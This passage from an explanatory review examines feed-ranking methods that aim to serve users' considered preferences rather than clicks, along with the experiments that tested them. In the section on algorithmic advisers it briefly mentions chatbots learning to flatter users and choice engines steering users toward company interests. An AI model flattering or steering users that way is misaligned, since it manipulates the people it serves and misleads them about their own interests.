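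Rate = μ + the sum over past sessions of [α₁β₁e^(−β₁s) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂s)]

Here μ is the rate without any influence from past sessions. A session prompts α₁ extra visits through system 1, and this effect fades at rate β₁. The corresponding quantities for system 2 are α₂ and β₂, with β₂ smaller than β₁.

With time in days, let β₁ = 4 and β₂ = 1. Suppose a tempting session has α₁ = 0.4 and α₂ = 0.1, and a valuable session has the reverse. Both prompt half an extra visit in total, but at different times:

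| Time since the session | Extra visits per day after a tempting session | Extra visits per day after a valuable session |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.70 | 0.80 |
| One day | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Two days | 0.01 | 0.05 |

A platform that counted visits would rate the sessions equally. The estimator instead finds the parameter values that make the recorded arrival times most probable, and links α₁ and α₂ to the features of what the person saw. The platform can then rank new items by their estimated effect on α₂. Agarwal and colleagues prove that enough data will separate the two effects if the model is right, the effects fade at different rates, and the content of sessions varies enough without depending on when the person visited before.

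They tested it on artificial data generated from the model itself, with 1,000 items. Ranking by the estimated system 2 effect achieved the highest utility possible in the simulation. Ranking by a mixture of both effects, which stood in for engagement, achieved only about half that utility once temptation and value were even slightly opposed. When the two effects faded at the same speed, the estimates of what the person valued were very poor.

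These results confirm the mathematics but not the assumption about people. The method also needs a lot of data. One test used 1,024 samples of 1,000 sessions each for a single simulated user. A real person who opened an app 20 times a day would take 140 years to produce that many sessions. Agarwal and colleagues suggest pooling data from people who behave alike, which would make the method practical but less tailored to each person.

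Habit is a more serious problem, and Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they do not model long-term addiction. The phone experiment by Allcott and colleagues showed that past use itself keeps people coming back. Anyone using the return-visit model would wrongly attribute that lasting effect to value, and would do the same for students who return only because their friends are there.

### Separating temptation from enrichment

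Anwar and colleagues model each item as having an enrichment value and a temptation value, and they use ratings as a second source of information alongside choices. In their model, temptation can influence both, but the key assumption is that people give enrichment more weight when they rate than when they choose.

In the earlier example, choices gave enrichment a weight of 0.4, so a documentary (enrichment 9, temptation 2) had a choice score of 4.8 and a comedy (enrichment 5, temptation 6) had 5.6. If ratings give enrichment a weight of 0.8, the documentary's rating is 7.6 and the comedy's is 5.2. A platform that knew both weights could recover enrichment as (3 × rating − choice score)/2, which gives 9 for the documentary and 5 for the comedy. If it instead assumed the reverse weights, treating ratings as more impulsive than choices, it would infer enrichment of 3.4 for the documentary and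 5.8 for the comedy from the same data, and would conclude that the comedy is better for the viewer.

Real platforms record choices but not choice scores, so the estimator fits all the unknown values together, including each user's weights. It finds the values that minimize the sum of squared errors in its predicted ratings, plus a penalty whenever it scores an option the person passed over higher than the one they chose. The estimator also needs data on what people do when they leave the platform. Anwar and colleagues assume that the appeal of these other activities follows a bell curve, and that a short survey can establish how enriching they are on average.

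In simulations with 1,000 users and 250 items, their recommender gave users more enrichment than four simpler recommenders, whether it knew the true values or had to estimate them. Of those four, ranking by clicks did better than ranking by ratings when the alternatives elsewhere were more tempting and less enriching. In that case, the most enriching items failed to hold users' attention, while clickable items kept them from turning to something worse.

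Anwar and colleagues also used the MovieLens collection, which contains 32 million real film ratings. It doesn't record which films people were recommended but didn't choose, so they simulated this from the dates of the ratings. They fitted their model on the assumption that temptation did not affect the ratings, then simulated viewers who behaved as the model predicted. Their recommender again did best. But because the simulated viewers followed the recommender's assumptions, the test shows how much better it would do if those assumptions were true, and provides no evidence that real viewers choose this way.

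None of these methods gives an exact answer, but Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues argue that even a range of plausible motives can be useful. If a pantry's algorithm can't determine whether the owner wants more crisps, it could wait before ordering the large bags. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) applies the same caution to suggesting outings. The system recommends a place only if the chance that the visit will be worth the journey exceeds a threshold. Otherwise, it suggests a safer option or makes no suggestion. For example, if a restaurant's estimated benefit is 6 with a standard error of 4, and the journey costs 5, the chance of a net gain is about 60%, so a system with a threshold of 80% would not suggest it.

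The rule starts from an estimate of what the person likes, so it inherits any bias in that estimate. Suppose a program infers from someone's late-night orders that they love a distant burger bar. With enough orders, it could reach 95% confidence that the trip is worth making, and the customer could still regret it every time, because the standard error measures only random variation and the customer is repeating the same mistake.

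## Feeds built on other objectives, and how they performed

Researchers have tested most methods for inferring considered preferences from behaviour only on simulated users or old data. But a few experiments have given real people recommendations optimised for something other than engagement.

### Recommending what people would ideally read

Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, asked 898 people to rate how much they actually wanted to read each of 52 news articles and how much they ideally would want to. They trained random forests on these ratings to predict both answers for ten of the articles from people's interest in the other 42. In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants responded to the 42 articles, and each received a recommendation for one of the ten. The recommended article was the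 one they were predicted to actually want most, the one they were predicted to ideally want most, or a random one.

The first two articles were the same for many people, so the main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom they differed. The "ideal" program was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, while the "actual" program was more likely to recommend an article about a paternity scandal.

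| Outcome (ratings on a seven-point scale) | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Thought the company had their interests at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

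People rated the ideal article higher on "time well spent", even though they enjoyed it less. The survey had no direct question about regret, and "time well spent" was the closest.

Everyone had to read the recommended article, even if they had turned it down, so the ratings leave out the main risk of an aspirational feed, that people will ignore it. A rough calculation can account for that risk if we assume that a rating of 1 means no benefit, that an unread article brings none, and that people who choose an article rate it like everyone else. An ideal recommendation is then worth 0.40 × 2.91 = 1.16 points on the "better off" question, and an actual one 0.52 × 2.20 = 1.14. On "time well spent", the actual recommendation scores higher, at 1.49 to 1.30. The advantage of the ideal recommendations therefore depends on people reading them.

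The experiment also didn't test a feed trained on real clicks, which might have done worse than either program. Both programs learned from survey answers, one about actual wants and the other about ideal ones. The experiment covered a single article, so it doesn't show whether anyone would keep using a service that recommended personal finance every day.

### Five rankers on three platforms

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* ran for much longer. The researchers recruited 9,386 American adults between July and October 2024 and had them install a browser extension that could rearrange their feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit. A random 2,729 kept the platforms' own ranking. The rest received one of five alternatives, which started in September or October and ran until February 2025:

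- **Uprank Bridging** moved posts and comments up if a classifier found qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning in them.
- **Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic** did the same, and moved insults, threats and moral outrage down.
- **Challenging Stereotypes** replaced the most political fifth of posts, mostly with ones that defied expectations about Democrats or Republicans.
- **Diverse Approval** replaced political and social posts with ones that a language model thought both average Republicans and average Democrats would value.
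- **Add News** inserted stories from 95 reliable outlets of varied politics, up to 15% of the feed.

The table gives each ranker's effect compared with the platforms' own ranking. Asterisks mark results significant at the 5% level. Polarisation combines how warmly people felt toward each party's supporters with how comfortable they were having them as friends. "Experiences" combines four questions about the previous two weeks, such as whether people had made a meaningful connection or seen something bad for the world. A negative number means worse experiences.

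| Ranker | Polarisation (SD) | Experiences (SD) | Facebook (min/day) | X (min/day) | Reddit (min/day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
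| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| Pooled | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.37* | +0.32* | −0.20* |

The fall in polarisation is small. On a 100-point thermometer, the gap between people's warmth toward their own side and toward the other side shrank by 1.5 points, from an average of about 40. The researchers compare this with a rise of about 0.6 points a year in recent decades, so the fall would undo two and a half years of the trend. The result is also rather uncertain, because the researchers had registered ten primary outcomes in advance. After a strict correction for testing that many, the decline in experiences would remain statistically significant but the fall in polarisation would not. Among people who had not used X before the rankers started, the estimated fall was about half as large and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

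Several other preregistered outcomes did not change detectably: well-being, empathy with the other side, support for partisan violence, beliefs about the other side's support for violence, and knowledge of the news, which even Add News did not improve. General trust in other people, a secondary outcome, rose by 0.06 standard deviations.

The pooled minutes almost exactly match the paper's figures for the two bridging rankers combined, so they are probably weak evidence about the other three. The plain average of all five rankers is −0.29 minutes on Facebook, +0.13 on X and −0.12 on Reddit.

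The researchers could change only the first few dozen posts each time someone loaded a page, and only on computers. A platform that changed its whole feed might therefore see larger effects, especially if people started writing posts to suit the new ranking. Many participants also dropped out, and only 3,739 completed the final survey in January, though the drop-out rate was similar with every ranker.

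Four of the five rankers were designed to reduce polarisation and the fifth to inform people. None was designed to give users what they would choose on reflection, so the experiment is a better test of whether a feed can serve a social goal than of whether it can correct for users' biases.

### Feeds that users specify

The Bonsai system, which El Malki and colleagues built for the social network Bluesky, lets users describe in writing the feed they want. Someone might ask for research on quantum computing and European politics but no outrage. A language model turns the request into a list of sources and a set of rules, which the user can edit. It then scores each post from 0 to 10 against the rules and removes any that score 0. The user also decides how much relevance, recency and popularity count in the final order.

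Fifteen people, all but one of them academics, used it for a median of 11 days in the summer of 2025. They built 36 feeds, 15 of which included instructions to filter something out. Annotators compared a sample of posts with the users' instructions and judged that 70% were relevant and 7% should have been excluded.

Four participants put serious work into their feeds and thought it worthwhile, and five made a few edits and were content with the result. The other six were dissatisfied with their first feed and either gave up on it or built another. One went back to the ordinary feed of accounts they followed, because most of the posts they liked came from there. Several wanted a feed that combined written instructions with learning from their behaviour, partly because they found some tastes, such as their sense of humour, hard to put into words.

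One participant liked being able to reply to a post without worrying that the feed would treat the reply as a request for more posts like it. This removes the inversion problem for replies, but it requires users to know and say what they want. The study had no comparison group and its participants were unusually motivated, so it mainly shows that such feeds are feasible.

*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* replaces written instructions with sliders for 19 values, each running from −1 to 1. A language model scores how strongly a post expresses each value, from 0 to 6. If a user sets tradition to 1 and wealth to −0.5, a post that scores 4 for tradition and 2 for wealth gets a total of 4 − 1 = 3.

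The researchers tested whether people could tell the resulting feed from X's own, using posts from each person's account. In the first experiment, 141 people saw a feed that promoted one of their most important values, and they picked it out 76.1% of the time. In the second, 250 people set the sliders themselves. They recognised their feed 72.6% of the time if they had moved one slider and 61.5% if they had moved more than one. Guessing would give 50%, so 61.5% is what we would expect if people recognised the feed in 23% of trials and guessed in the rest.

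People can recognise a feed without preferring it, and the researchers did not ask which one they would rather use. Each experiment also took place in a single session. The results show that the controls have an effect people can notice, which users of "Not interested" buttons often doubt, but they don't show that anyone would be better off with the controls.

### Algorithms as advisers

A slider or a written request records what a person wants at the moment of asking, which they may not have thought through. Ludwig and colleagues propose algorithms that act as "thought partners" and help people work out what they want. They contrast this with using machine learning to target nudges, for example by finding the best way to push a particular person toward saving more. A thought partner would first help that person decide whether to save more.

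They think such an algorithm could narrow the options before a choice and carry out the choice afterwards. It could also explain what the options mean. For example, 47% of people who received a summons for a minor offence in New York City failed to appear in court. When researchers redesigned the form so that the time and place were easy to find, the rate fell by 7 percentage points. Ludwig and colleagues gave the old form to a language model, which produced a clear summary within seconds.

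The court experiment is good evidence that some apparent choices reflect confusion, but it is less relevant to a feed, where people usually understand the options. Save More Tomorrow, the savings programme that Ludwig and colleagues use as their main model, is more useful here. The adviser's software usually recommended the highest saving rate the plan allowed, and he noticed that the average worker "shuts down and does nothing" on hearing it. So he first asked how much people were willing to save, and capped the recommended increase at five percentage points for anyone reluctant to go further. The designer of an aspirational feed could similarly start with a few documentaries among the comedies.

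Sunstein (2024), in *Brave New World?*, describes a similar tool that he calls a choice engine. A person supplies facts and preferences, and the engine recommends one or more options. Someone buying a car might learn that a model costing $800 more would save $8,000 in fuel. Present bias leads buyers to neglect such savings, and Sunstein calls the resulting costs to their future selves "internalities". A choice engine could simply list the options, make bad ones harder to choose, for instance by asking "are you sure?", or forbid them. Sunstein generally favours leaving people free to choose.

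He also argues that treating everyone alike can help the wrong people. There is evidence that calorie labels affect people with good self-control more than people who lack it. Graphic warnings on sugary drinks have a similar problem, and the average person in one large sample would have paid about $1 not to see them. A personalised engine could in principle warn only the people who would benefit.

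But Sunstein warns that a choice engine may have biases of its own, or serve the company that runs it, for instance by steering workers into high-fee retirement plans. A thought partner trained on users' approval could also learn to flatter them, as chatbots have. No one has yet tested either proposal on a feed, so the case for them rests on analogies with savings and shopping.

### Choosing a signal and a time horizon

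A company that replaces clicks with surveys must still decide what to optimise, because the wording of the survey question determines which preference the feed serves. Going by the results of the experiment by Khambatta and colleagues, a company that asked readers whether they had enjoyed the article would have kept the "actual" program, while one that asked whether they felt better off would have switched to the "ideal" one.

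Surveys also produce little data. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* placed a question in participants' feeds about once a week. The five questions it reports drew about 10,800 answers over the whole study, little more than one per participant, and showed no effects. A large platform has far more users and can use a sample of answers to correct its predictions for everyone, but it will still have much less data on any one person's considered preferences than on their clicks.

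People can also game a new signal. The bridging rankers were meant to reward nuance, but the researchers dropped that signal after finding that their classifier for it mostly rewarded long comments. If they had kept it, anyone who noticed could have moved their comments up the feed by padding them. Surveys have a similar weakness if one person's answers affect what others see, because organised groups can then use their answers to promote their own content. People have little reason to lie when their instructions affect only their own feed, as in Bonsai.

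According to *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, industry experience suggests that users take about three months to adjust to a new ranking. Most participants had used their new ranking for at least that long by the final survey, so the small effects in that study are unlikely to be just a reaction to novelty. Novelty could explain the enthusiasm of some Bonsai users after 11 days.

But a longer test helps little if it measures only active time. The decline in reported experiences suggests that people did not welcome at least some of the reduction in their time on Facebook.

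### Who sets the goal

Challenging Stereotypes and Add News caused most of that decline. Both inserted posts that researchers had chosen, often from accounts that users did not follow. The researchers suggest that these posts may have displaced ones that users valued, or that users simply found bad news and challenges to their beliefs unpleasant. Experiences worsened by 0.05 standard deviations among Democrats and by a statistically insignificant 0.015 among everyone else. This is some evidence for the objection that designers impose their own tastes, and that the harm falls unevenly. Rearranging posts already in the feed did not detectably worsen experiences.

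Letting users set the goal avoids that objection, but they may shut out opposing political views. When Milli and colleagues simulated a feed from Twitter users' stated preferences, it mostly dropped posts from the other political side. Some Bonsai users saw the danger themselves, and one said it "just feels bad" to write such rules explicitly. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* suggests limiting how far any user can turn a value up or down. Someone has to set that limit, which brings back the designer's judgement in a weaker form.

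A reasonable compromise is to let users choose the goal and to use the designer's preferences only to decide between posts that users value about equally. The ranker that demoted toxic posts came closest to this. It reduced polarisation without detectably worsening users' experiences, although nobody had asked those users whether they wanted it.

### Friction or a new objective

Limits and breaks make it easier to stop using a feed without changing its ranking. El Malki and colleagues describe MyTime, an app that let people schedule their use of apps they considered a poor use of time. Users spent 21% less time on those apps and no less on the ones they found useful. In the phone experiment by Allcott and colleagues, limits that people set themselves reduced use by 16%.

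The new rankers changed time spent by smaller amounts, increasing it in some cases and reducing it in others, but they weren't designed to reduce overuse. For someone who stays up too late watching videos they enjoy, the existing evidence favours a limit. But a limit doesn't improve the posts people see before it takes effect, so someone who spends 20 minutes a day reading quarrels may need a different feed more than a shorter session. A limit could also be combined with a different feed. No experiment has yet compared a limit with a new objective among the same users.

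### What a new objective costs the company

A platform that sells advertising earns less when people spend less time on it. Participants in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* averaged about 5.5 minutes a day on Facebook, 3 on X and 1.8 on Reddit, counting only computer use. The pooled effects amount to roughly 7% less time on Facebook, 11% more on X and 11% less on Reddit. These changes are large enough to matter to a business, although the paper's subtitle promises less polarisation "without sacrificing engagement". They are smaller than the 20% that Facebook lost in 2020 when it tested a nearly chronological feed, though that test changed the whole feed.

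The increase on X suggests that its ranking was not maximizing the time users spent there. If so, a company can sometimes improve its feed by other standards without losing engagement. But the effect depended heavily on the method. Diverse Approval reduced time on X by about a sixth.

Subscriptions could replace some lost advertising revenue. In the experiment by Khambatta and colleagues, ideal recommendations got 23% fewer readers, but people said they would pay 35 cents a month more. If advertising revenue fell in line with readership, the extra 35 cents would cover the loss only if the company had been earning less than about $1.50 a month per user from advertising. People's answers about what they would pay are also a poor guide to what they do pay.

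Khambatta and colleagues expect companies to resist the change for this reason. They suggest that governments encourage platforms to disclose what their algorithms optimise and to give users more control over it. For example, a setting could let users ask for more posts about retirement saving and fewer about celebrities.
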